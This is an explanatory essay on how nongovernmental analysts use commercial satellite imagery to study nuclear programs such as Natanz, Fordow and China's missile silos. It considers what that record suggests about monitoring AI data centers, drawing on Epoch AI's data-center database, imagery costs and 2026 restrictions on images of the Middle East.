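# Nongovernmental Satellite Analysis of Nuclear Programs as a Model for Monitoring AI Data Centers

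## Who watches nuclear sites from space, and why AI data centers invite comparison

Nongovernmental analysts of nuclear programs buy commercial satellite images of places where a country may be making material for nuclear weapons, work out what the images show, and publish their findings. This work took off around 2000 and has focused mainly on Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and China. Think tanks, university groups and nonprofits do most of it. They are independent in that they work outside government, but they are not necessarily neutral. Some employ former officials, and some campaign for particular policies.

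More recently, a handful of organizations have used the same satellites to study AI data centers, the large buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, someone will have to check that everyone complies, and the nuclear work is probably the closest thing to a track record for doing that without entering the sites.

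### How sharp images came onto the market

For decades, only governments could observe the Earth from orbit. CORONA, a joint project of the CIA and the US Air Force, first photographed the Soviet Union in 1960. By the time the program ended in 1972, its resolution, the ground distance covered by one pixel, had improved from 12 m to 1.5 m, according to Pabian (2015) in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*.

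The public got far less detail. Landsat, the US government's civilian program, offered images at 80 m resolution from 1972. The French satellite SPOT-1 brought 10 m resolution in early 1986, shortly before the Chernobyl accident. The press misread satellite images of the accident, and *Secrets for Sale* (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000) lists the number of reactors reported on fire among the early mistakes. Indian satellites reached 5.8 m in the mid-1990s. Researchers who had a hint of where to look used images like these to locate a reactor in Algeria and the nuclear test sites of India and Pakistan.

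The big change came in September 1999, when the Colorado company Space Imaging launched the Ikonos satellite. The US government had loosened its rules earlier in the decade, and from January 2000 anyone could buy Ikonos images, which had a resolution of about 1 m. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, was among the first customers. John Pike, who ran its imagery project, published a picture of the No Dong missile site in North Korea, from which the country had launched a missile over Japan in 1998. NOVA's *Spy Photos That Made History* calls this the first time a nongovernmental group used high-resolution commercial imagery to examine a site that worried US intelligence.

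Pike was struck by the missile site's lack of rail links, paved roads, fuel tanks and staff housing. "It's the mouse that roared," he told the *New York Times* (Broad, 2000, *Spy Photos of Korea Missile Site Bring Dispute*). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official at the head of a conservative policy group, found the same modest base alarming because it suggested that a very poor country could threaten the United States with very little. The two men disagreed about what the base meant, not about what was on the ground, so a sharper picture would not have settled their disagreement.

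By June 2000, FAS had spent $50,000 on images of secret sites in seven countries, including the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Satellites Evolve Into Private Eye in the Sky* (2000). Jeffrey Richelson, a satellite expert at the private National Security Archive, called much of the group's analysis "half-baked."

The best resolution of commercial satellite images improved to 50 cm in 2008 and 31 cm in 2014, when the US government lowered its limit for American sellers to 25 cm. Pabian recalls that researchers forecasting in 1990 expected nothing finer than 1 m and thought that cost would exclude all but a select few. In early 2000, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite with a resolution better than 2 m; by 2015 there were nearly 30. Moric (2022) used a looser threshold of 5 m in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for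 Nuclear Verification* and counted 300 systems in operation in September 2021, including radar satellites, which can capture images through cloud and at night.

### What 10 m, 1 m and 30 cm images show

At 10 m resolution, one pixel covers 100 square meters of ground. The same area fills 100 pixels at 1 m and about 1,100 at 30 cm.

An analyst can make out cleared land, new roads and the outlines of large buildings in images with 10 m resolution. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply such images free and pass over the same place every five days, so they work well for detecting changes at a site. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) describes the usual routine, in which analysts spot a change in the free image and then buy a sharper one.

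Vehicles become visible at 1 m resolution. An analyst can tell a truck from a tank, or see that an aircraft is on a runway, but cannot identify its type (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*).

At a resolution of around 30 cm, analysts can tell a sedan from a station wagon and pick out building vents and manhole covers. This level of detail matters a great deal for data centers because much of the analysis depends on counting the fans on cooling equipment. The cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, have fans 5.5 m across, according to *Methodology*, which describes how the research group Epoch AI studies data centers. A fan of that size spans about 18 pixels at 30 cm and five or six at 1 m. At 10 m it spans only about half a pixel and can't be made out. Many cooling units have much smaller fans.

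No ordinary optical image, at any resolution, shows what is under a finished roof.

### The groups, and an older idea

Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy*, a survey from 2019, put the number of major groups and individuals tracking illicit nuclear activity at 17. Seven organizations account for most of the work that matters here:

- The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, which the physicist David Albright founded and leads. Its acronym is ISIS, so "the Institute" is the safer short name. It concentrates on secretive weapons programs, and Albright, Burkhard and Lach, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation*, credit such work with changing government policies, which is of course the Institute's own view of itself.
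- FAS, which scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project set up in 1945. Its specialty is counting weapons. In 2010 Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had just settled on an estimate of 5,100 American warheads when the government declassified the real figure, 5,113.
- The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues there are known for working out where a photograph was taken and for building 3-D models of suspect buildings.
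- Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led a team that included Frank Pabian, a former weapons inspector.
- 38 North, which covers only North Korea. The Stimson Center's *38 North* program dates from 2010.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank that also publishes imagery reports on North Korea.
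- Open Nuclear Network, which chose Vienna as its home because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and many arms control diplomats are there. It started with the Korean Peninsula and has since widened its scope.

The idea that people outside government should check on nuclear programs is much older than the satellites. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces it to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Cold War fears of spying then pushed it aside, while governments secretly developed surveillance planes and satellites for their own exclusive use.

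Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the Pugwash disarmament movement, revived the idea in 1992 under the name "societal verification." Inspectors had just learned that Iraq had done undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly beyond the reach of routine inspections. Rotblat wanted a treaty that would give citizens a duty and a protected right to report violations by their own state. Insiders could report on recruitment, purchasing and the nature of the research. People outside the program could watch construction and transport, and look for effects on the surrounding area. A proposal to add such a clause to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons failed.

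Rotblat wanted citizens to watch their own governments, but most satellite analysts live in the United States or Western Europe and watch other people's. Al-Sayed and colleagues borrow the phrase "selective gaze" to describe this focus, which is mainly on countries that the United States and its allies already distrust. The monitoring of AI data centers has so far been closer to Rotblat's plan, since most of the sites under study belong to American companies and are in the United States.

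### Enough nuclear technology to follow the cases

There are two main routes to the material for a bomb, and they look quite different from above.

One way to make material for a nuclear weapon is to enrich uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium in which that share is about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Centrifuges don't need a tall building or an enormous power supply, so the plant can look like an ordinary factory or be built underground. Analysts look for ventilation systems, electrical substations and tight security, and sometimes for the cylinders that hold the gas.

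The other route is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs and then has to be extracted from the used fuel at a separate chemical plant. How much plutonium a reactor can make depends on how much heat it produces, which engineers measure in thermal megawatts (MWt). The reactor releases this heat through a cooling tower or into a river or the sea, and outsiders can look for signs of that. Frank von Hippel, a nuclear expert at Princeton, paid $500 for an Ikonos image in 2000 and saw water flowing from the two reactors that made plutonium for India's weapons, so they were evidently running.

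Signs of cooling can also mislead analysts. The two reactors at China's CFR-600 plant are designed to create more weapons-usable material than they consume, and they use liquid sodium instead of water as a coolant. Krawec warns that they would probably give off no visible steam even at full power, so a lack of steam doesn't show that they are off. Water flowing back into the sea was a better clue, and it suggested that at least one reactor was operating.

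IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to measure material, which satellites cannot do, and compare the results with what governments have declared. The agency has also had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001. Inspectors can go only where agreements and governments let them, so much is left for outside analysts to study. When inspectors do get in, their findings supply ground truth, meaning direct evidence from a site that anyone can use to check earlier interpretations of images. AI has no comparable inspectorate, so ground truth about data centers has to come from building permits, utility companies, official photographs and the owners themselves.

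### What an AI data center is, and why anyone counts them

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an operator or hardware owner and run hardware specialized for AI. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, and their power capacity is comparable to the demand of a fair-sized city. Their size is measured in IT power and H100-equivalents. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

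Computing capacity matters to AI governance because it limits who can train the most powerful models and how many copies can run at once. It is also harder to hide than algorithms or data, which can cross a border unseen, because a million chips need land, power lines and a lot of cooling. This is why it is compared to plutonium and enriched uranium, the scarce ingredients that nuclear inspectors track. The comparison is loose because chips have many ordinary commercial uses, and a data center can switch from running a chatbot to training a new model with no change visible from above.

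Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a free public database, on November 4, 2025. It combines satellite images with permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity, cost and construction schedule. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes an initial list of 13 US sites with a total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of the H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By late November 2026 the list had grown to 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, though Epoch AI thinks the list still misses about half of the world's AI computing capacity.

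Two entries in the database show why power and computing capacity need separate columns. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, has the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, and a computing capacity of about 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power, at 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity, at about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. The difference comes from the chips, which satellite images can't show.

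Krawec has done both nuclear and AI work. After working at the IAEA, Krawec contributed to Epoch AI's database and then wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That report responds to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. Krawec accepts that images can't show the chips, but defends using them to check construction and visible equipment and to make broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are not far apart, since the value of the images depends largely on what one wants to learn from them.

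### Five jobs

It helps to judge the record one job at a time, because a group can be very good at one and hopeless at another.

1. Finding a site that nobody has publicly pointed out. In 2021 researchers found three fields in northern China with room for 320 new missile silos. Finding is the job that makes headlines.

2. Identifying it, which means telling a data center from a warehouse, or a reactor from something else that is large and round. The foundation of a hotel in Iran once passed for the beginnings of a reactor.

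3. Sizing it: how much plutonium or enriched uranium a plant could make in a year, or how many chips a building could power. A sensible answer is a range, and the width of the range decides what the answer is good for.

4. Following it over months or years, to learn whether construction is on schedule and whether the finished plant is running. Here the analyst already knows where to look and can compare one date with another. Construction is much the easier half, since a completed building may look the same whether it is busy or idle.

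5. Refuting a false claim about it. This can take less evidence than the other jobs, because one impossible detail may be enough. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group announced that a Tehran company was hiding a nuclear facility in its basement. Within a week Lewis's team had shown, among other things, that the place was too small for the machinery. The AI counterpart so far is milder. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, although an image from earlier that month showed a site where workers had yet to finish the foundations. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, as the Federation of American Scientists' report concedes.

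## Where the first lead to a site comes from

Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometers. At 1 m resolution that is 1.6 trillion pixels, far more than any think tank could have bought in 2002, let alone studied. Analysts therefore need a lead, information from outside the imagery about where to look. It might be an exile's tip, a line in a newspaper or a purchase record for unusual equipment.

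Independent analysts have almost never found a secret nuclear plant or reactor without a lead from someone who already knew about it. In the best-known cases, the lead came from an intelligence agency, an exile group, the IAEA or the government that owned the site. The analysts then pinned down the location, sometimes corrected the account of what the building was for, and published images that anyone could check. The main exception is a set of missile silo fields in China, and searching for data centers is more like that case than the others.

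### Natanz and Arak, 2002

On August 14, 2002, an exiled opposition group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two "top secret" nuclear facilities that Iran was building at Natanz and Arak, using front companies as cover. The State Department declined to comment that day because the accusations involved intelligence matters. The announcement set off one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*.

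David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute had only "crude geographical information" from the exiles (Albright and Hinderstein 2003, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*). They searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, a satellite company, and found an image of the Natanz site from September 16, 2002. They bought it, along with one of Arak.

That image was taken a month after the press conference. DigitalGlobe's competitor, Space Imaging, photographed the same site on September 20, according to its *Satellite Images of Iran Nuclear Facilities* (2004). Since two rival satellites photographed the same patch of desert within four days, the companies or their customers had probably been following the news.

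CNN broke the story on December 12, 2002. In *U.S. has photos of secret Iran nuclear sites*, Ensor (2002) called the images and the experts' conclusions the first evidence for what the dissidents had long claimed. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published its own analysis, *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the same day.

Arak was the easier of the two to identify. The site looked like heavy-water plants that the analysts knew from Pakistan and elsewhere, and in CNN's *Experts Believe Iran May Be Developing Nuclear Capabilities* (2002), Hinderstein singled out a Z-shaped structure. Heavy water is water enriched in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Reactors that need it can run on unenriched uranium and are good at making plutonium. Iran's one declared power reactor project, at Bushehr, didn't use heavy water, and its research reactors used too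 little to justify a plant, so the heavy water had no obvious use. The Institute looked for a suitable reactor, finished or under construction, and correctly found none. In May 2003, Iran told the IAEA that it planned a 40 MWt heavy-water reactor at Arak, with construction due to start in 2004.

The Institute disagreed with its lead on Natanz. The exiles had called the site a fuel fabrication plant, which would turn uranium into reactor fuel, but Albright and Hinderstein thought that unlikely. They wrote that, judging by the buildings, the site possibly held an enrichment plant, most likely one using gas centrifuges. Hinderstein repeated this the next morning on CNN, in *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002). The Institute also credited "other sources" for the assessment and mentioned confidential ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the image.

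Iran had agreed to a visit by inspectors before the Institute's report came out, so the publicity doesn't seem to have forced Iran to let them in. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president about both sites in September 2002, citing the August news reports, and obtained agreement to a visit that autumn. The visit slipped from October to December, and then Iran asked for another delay. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* places the move to February just before the Institute's report. The publicity may have made a further postponement awkward.

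ElBaradei finally saw Natanz during a visit to Iran on February 21–22, 2003. Iran declared two enrichment plants there, a pilot plant with more than 100 of its roughly 1,000 centrifuges in place and a much larger commercial plant still under construction. The Arms Control Association later reported that the project was further along than the agency had realized. Iran also confirmed the heavy-water plant at Arak, which meant the Institute had identified both sites correctly.

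A few weeks later, Albright and Hinderstein estimated the size of the commercial plant. The two main underground halls each measured about 190 by 170 meters, for a combined floor area of roughly 60,000 square meters. Allowing about one square meter per centrifuge, plus some slack, they estimated that the plant would hold around 50,000 machines. That June, the IAEA reported that Iran planned to install more than 50,000. The agreement is impressive, but it isn't a clean test of image analysis because Albright and Hinderstein wrote after ElBaradei's visit and used information that had leaked from it.

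### Who knew first

The exiles got most of the credit for Natanz. In March 2005, President George W. Bush repeated their version, telling reporters that a dissident group had revealed the facilities to the world. George Tenet had already disputed that version in February 2004, when he was director of the CIA, saying it was "flat wrong" to claim that the opposition's reports had surprised his officers.

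The best contemporary evidence for Tenet's side comes from Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade journal *NuclearFuel*. In December 2002 Hibbs wrote that US analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak for about a year, based on high-resolution reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. According to Hibbs's sources, US officials gave the IAEA precise coordinates around the middle of 2002, and a few people in Vienna began examining commercial images of the two sites. Gerami and Goldschmidt also place the US briefing nearly three months before the press conference.

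Jeffrey Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) reconstructs how the site became public. In his account, the United States watched Iran dig two enormous holes and told the IAEA. At about the same time, somebody leaked the information to the NCRI, an Iranian exile group, which garbled it. Lewis credits Hinderstein with first publicly identifying Natanz as a centrifuge site. The claim that the NCRI discovered Natanz persisted, and Lewis responded a year later with *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007).

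In August 2025, ProPublica reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which went public two years later. Its sources were current and former Israeli intelligence officials who asked for anonymity and have an obvious interest in taking credit. The report doesn't fit neatly with Lewis's guess that the leak came from the American side. In both accounts, however, the exiles were passing on someone else's intelligence, and no outside analyst spotted the site in an image.

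If a spy agency planted the lead, the Institute is in a slightly uncomfortable position, because its images gave seemingly independent support to a disclosure the agency wanted. But the support was real, since anyone could buy the images and the analysts corrected the tip's main error rather than simply repeating it.

The exiles' later leads show why that kind of checking matters. They named an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, as another secret nuclear facility. Inspectors visited three locations there, took environmental samples and found no sign of nuclear material. Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* quotes an IAEA official as saying that nothing the group had reported since 2002 had led the agency to a smoking gun. The group also made the false 2015 claim about a Tehran basement known as Lavizan-3.

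A wrong lead that includes a location is much easier to deal with than a vague one. Lewis illustrates this in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* with a case from Burma. Villagers who had no satellites or training, but knew where their houses had been, told a local newspaper that the government had taken their farms and flattened their village to build an arms factory. The government denied it, arrested the journalists and seized copies of the paper. Lewis and colleagues located the site, bought images of it and found a giant factory that looked just like others run by the state arms maker.

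### Pictures that nobody had looked at

Analysts missed these sites mostly for reasons other than a lack of images. Ikonos had photographed Arak on August 18, 2001, a year before the press conference, but the image would have meant nothing to anyone without a reason to study it. The case of Natanz is less clear, because the earliest images that the Institute and Space Imaging published date from September 2002, after the press conference.

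Syria's reactor is a starker example. Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria in September 2007, and for weeks neither government would say what it had been. Press reports suggested a nuclear target and gave a rough location. The Institute searched for the site, and in late October it published an image from that August of a large, nearly square building beside the river. Within days a satellite company found an image of the same building from September 2003. Anyone could therefore have bought an image of the reactor four years before the bombing, but outsiders first identified it seven weeks after it was destroyed. The US government released its own evidence in April 2008, including photographs taken inside the building, which a satellite could not have provided.

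The enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, was found in a similar way. President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran admitted to the IAEA in a letter that it had a second enrichment plant. ProPublica reports that the Mossad and American and British intelligence had been tracking movements in and out of the mountain. After the three governments named the area, outside analysts matched it to a set of tunnel entrances within days. The IAEA then reviewed older commercial satellite images and found that crews had worked there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran has many tunnels, many of them military, and the ones at Fordow didn't stand out until someone revealed their purpose.

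In the third case, analysts would not have needed a tip about the location. Yongbyon is North Korea's main nuclear complex, and they had been studying images of it for years. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker and two Stanford colleagues a modern centrifuge hall there, in a building once used to make reactor fuel. The officials said the hall held 2,000 machines. From above, the building looked like any other long industrial building, and no outside group had identified the hall before the visit.

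The Institute often got its first lead this way even for the sites it studied most. When it published images of new tunnel entrances at Isfahan, another Iranian nuclear site, Albright told RFE/RL that the IAEA had discovered the tunnel complex there first.

This list is biased because governments keep many of their finds secret. The public record may therefore overstate or understate how much analysts depend on leaks. If an analyst is the first to publicly identify a site that a spy agency has known about for years, outsiders can't tell this from a genuine discovery. But it's hard to name a single clandestine enrichment plant or reactor that an independent group found by searching satellite images without a prior lead.

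### China's missile silos, 2021

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis's group in Monterey, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in China's Gansu province. No government had publicly identified the site.

Eveleth did start with a clue. China had been building a small number of new silos at a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, and Hans Kristensen of FAS had already described them. Crews there covered the holes with large domes while they worked. The domes were a good signature, a visible feature that distinguishes one kind of facility from others. So Eveleth searched images of China's northern deserts for more domes and found them near Yumen in a huge grid, roughly 3 km apart.

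Matt Korda of FAS then tried the same thing elsewhere and found a second silo field near Hami, in Xinjiang, about 380 km to the northwest. FAS published the finding in late July. Domes covered only 14 holes by then, and workers had cleared ground for another 19, but the outline of the grid suggested about 110 silos. In August, a researcher at an institute of the US Air Force's university published evidence of a third field, near Ordos. That discovery used commercial images but was not independent of the government.

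The images came from Planet, an American company with more than 200 satellites, which says it photographs the Earth's whole land mass every day. In 2002, an analyst who wanted to check a suspicious patch of desert had to hope that someone had photographed it. By 2021, there was nearly always a picture from the previous week, and another from the year before for comparison. Planet's daily images are much coarser than 30 cm resolution, but they are sharp enough to show a dome the size of a large building.

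Some Chinese media and internet users said the holes near Yumen were foundations for a wind farm. Gansu does have some of the largest wind farms in the world, and turbines also stand in rows in the desert. But turbines usually stand well under a kilometer apart, and builders don't put up domes to pour their foundations. The domes also matched those at Jilantai, where the silos were not in much doubt. That November the Pentagon's annual report on China's military described the fields as missile silos.

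After FAS reported the second field, US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, wrote on Twitter that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" about the threat. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, two political scientists writing for Good Authority, took this as all but a confirmation. They thought the command had probably known about the fields for a long time and had kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy on China. Once outsiders had published, it could agree with them without revealing anything about its own satellites.

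So even the best find in the record was probably new only to the public. It was still valuable, because people without a security clearance learned something important that no official had shown them. Beijing may also not have minded the discovery. James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert, suggested that China might be playing a "shell game," moving a smaller number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker couldn't tell which ones were full. If so, China would want others to count the silos.

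The search was feasible because China had built hundreds of copies of the same structure outdoors, each with a distinctive cover. An enrichment plant has no such repeated, visible feature, and a country may have only one plant.

In November 2026 the Institute published images of tunnels near Behjatabad, in central Iran. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes the location as previously unidentified. The site is halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, a buried site near Natanz, and about 62 km from each. Visible construction began in December 2025. By November 24, 2026, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints, a perimeter wall and what looked like a storage area for explosives. The Institute expected the finished site to cover about 50 square kilometers.

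The Institute concluded that a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out." Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought the site could be a new missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, because its location and tunnel entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases, but he added that it was too early to tell. By contrast, none of the features Cook describes is specific to nuclear work, and a nuclear purpose could not be ruled out for almost any guarded tunnel complex in Iran. It would therefore be premature to count Behjatabad as a nuclear site. It would also be premature to count it as a site that analysts found for themselves, because Cook does not say what drew the Institute to it.

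### How Epoch AI finds data centers

The owners of AI data centers usually announce them because they want investors, customers, tax breaks and a connection to the electricity grid, all of which are difficult to get in secret. Press releases therefore often provide the kind of lead that nuclear analysts wait years to get.

Epoch AI draws its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media posts, commercial databases and its own earlier research on clusters of AI chips. That earlier research included OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The lead to the Goodnight data center, also in Texas, came from Aterio, a data company. *The New York Times* alerted the researchers to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

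In the Mississippi case, the researchers had only an approximate lead. They had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers. They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those at an Amazon data center in Indiana that the researchers had identified before.

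This is close to what Eveleth did with the domes. Amazon, like the Chinese missile forces, reuses its designs, so one confirmed example helps analysts find the next. But this search was about as easy as an imagery search gets, because the design was familiar, the newspaper had narrowed the location to an area less than 1/800 the size of Iran, and nobody had tried to hide the buildings.

If Epoch AI's researchers can't find the site in images, they return to text and use AI tools to search for documents that mention the project. These often give a more exact address, especially building and air quality permits. American data centers normally need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and local governments tend to post such permits online, whereas outsiders had no equivalent records to look up for Natanz.

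Searching around a known data center can reveal others. While looking for one part of Prometheus, a Meta data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Searching this way is also a sensible deliberate strategy, since data centers cluster where land is cheap and the power supply is strong. Of Epoch AI's ways of finding a first lead, it is the only one that could reveal a facility whose owner had said nothing about it.

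Epoch AI acknowledges that its method will miss data centers that don't appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where permits are public and there are many reporters. Elsewhere, it includes smaller sites to make its coverage more even, but it often lacks permit documents.

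These methods have had little testing against concealment. An owner who wanted to hide a data center would skip the press release and could get the permit through a shell company or build where permits are not published. Epoch AI would then be in the same position as the Institute before August 2002, with good images available but no particular reason to look at any one of them.

### Estimating what is missing

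Epoch AI's estimated coverage of the world's AI computing capacity rose from about 15% at the launch in November 2025 to 46% by December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

To estimate what share of the world's AI computing capacity their list covers, the researchers divide the estimated capacity of all the listed sites by an estimate of the world total. The world total comes from sales data rather than images. A small number of companies design nearly all AI chips, and the largest ones publish their revenue. Epoch AI uses figures like these to maintain a separate database of chip sales, which gives a running total of the computing capacity sold. Any capacity in that total that isn't accounted for by the list must be at other sites.

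The interval is wide. If coverage is 79%, the computing capacity missing from the list is about a quarter as large as the capacity on it. At 46% it is slightly larger, and at 30% it is more than twice as large. So the researchers know they are missing a lot, but the high estimate of how much is about nine times the low one.

A data center can also be missing from the list without being hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to big ones, so some of the gap is sites it could describe but has chosen not to. Some chips may be in a warehouse or in transit. The two percentages also aren't perfectly comparable, because the first used chips delivered and the second uses capacity deployed. Still, the rise from 15% to 46% is far too large for differences in definition alone to explain.

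A more serious weakness of the total, which would matter if someone were trying to cheat, is that it includes only the chips that the sales estimate captures. If a government made chips in a secret factory and installed them in an undiscovered building, they would be missing from both the count of chips at known sites and the total, so coverage would look higher than it was. Chip sales can therefore point to undiscovered sites only when the estimate includes the chips installed there.

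Nuclear analysts have nothing as good as the chip sales database, though they have a few things that resemble it. The closest example is in the same IAEA report that described the visit to Natanz. Inspectors had repeatedly asked another country about nuclear material it might have sent to Iran. The supplier eventually confirmed the transfers, and Iran then admitted that in 1991 it had received 1,800 kg of uranium compounds. It had never reported the material, which was now at a laboratory it had never declared. As with the database, the method is to compare what the seller shipped with what the buyer admits to having. But getting an answer from the supplier took the IAEA's authority, and the answer covered only one set of shipments rather than worldwide trade.

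In the 1980s Frank von Hippel, Albright and others found a way to estimate a country's total plutonium production from outside, without finding a single building. Dissolving used reactor fuel to extract plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that stays in the atmosphere for years. They took the amount in the air, subtracted what Western plants were known to have released, and attributed most of the rest to the Soviet Union, which gave them a rough figure for its production. The method works better for a superpower than for a small program, whose krypton would be lost among the emissions of commercial plants. It doesn't work for enriched uranium, because centrifuges don't release krypton.

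For a country like Iran, analysts must rely mostly on assumptions. After the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group, examined how quickly Iran might enrich enough uranium for a small arsenal at secret sites. Its *Iran Watch Newsletter* (2025) explains that the analysis covers several scenarios, based on estimates of the centrifuges and material that Iran may have hidden or salvaged. These estimates serve the same purpose as chip sales do for Epoch AI, but Iran makes its own centrifuges and publishes no accounts for them.

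## Buying images, and losing access to them

Once analysts have a location, they need pictures of it, ideally from several dates. The Institute could check Natanz in 2002 because DigitalGlobe, now part of Vantor, had photographed the site and was willing to sell the image. By 2026 there were far more satellites, but for much of the year the largest American image companies restricted sales of new images of Iran, in at least one case because the US government had asked.

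### What images cost

Sentinel-2 provides free but coarse images. Google Earth's free images are much sharper, but they are available only for certain dates, and the latest may be many months old.

Analysts have to pay for anything better. They can buy an image from a company's archive, which is the only way to see how a site looked in the past, or pay for tasking, in which a satellite takes a new image of a place they choose. Resellers handle both kinds of order for several satellite companies. Epoch AI's images of the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, came from the European company Airbus through Apollo Mapping, an American reseller.

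Planet's daily images have a resolution of 3 m, according to NASA, while its SkySat satellites take 50 cm images of chosen places. The Federation of American Scientists notes that most of the equipment analysts look for at data centers shows up only at 50 cm or better.

The same report puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the place, the resolution and the seller. A group that wants one sharp image a month of 50 sites, each covering 10 square kilometers, would need to buy 6,000 square kilometers of imagery a year. At $15 per square kilometer, it would pay $90,000 a year, about what a think tank would spend on one more analyst. At $300, it would pay $1.8 million a year, about the cost of a whole department.

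The true figure is probably nearer the low end. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). If each $300 image covered one site, the year's 600 images would cost $180,000. Minimum order sizes can raise the bill for small sites, and new images usually cost more than old ones. But a group that checked free images first, as is usual, might need to buy only four a year per site, which would cut any of these totals by two-thirds.

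The cost of images limits how often a group can look, but the work is still affordable. Restrictions that delay or ban image sales are harder to deal with because a bigger budget may not help.

### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Within days, news organizations were using commercial satellite images to report what Washington had not. Before the Pentagon had given details of the strike, CNN showed the wrecked operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Several outlets found that the United States had probably hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing about 175 people. Much of this work relied on images from Planet.

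On March 6, Planet told customers that it would hold new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours, instead of releasing them within a few hours as usual. The delay didn't cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether the government had asked for it, according to TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours* (2026). But that same day, a researcher found that images of the Iranian coast that were viewable a day earlier had disappeared, Hvylya reports, citing *The Economist*.

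Less than a week later, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and widened it to all of Iran and "nearby allied bases," Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The company had consulted experts inside and outside government. Its spokesperson denied that the change came from a government directive, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

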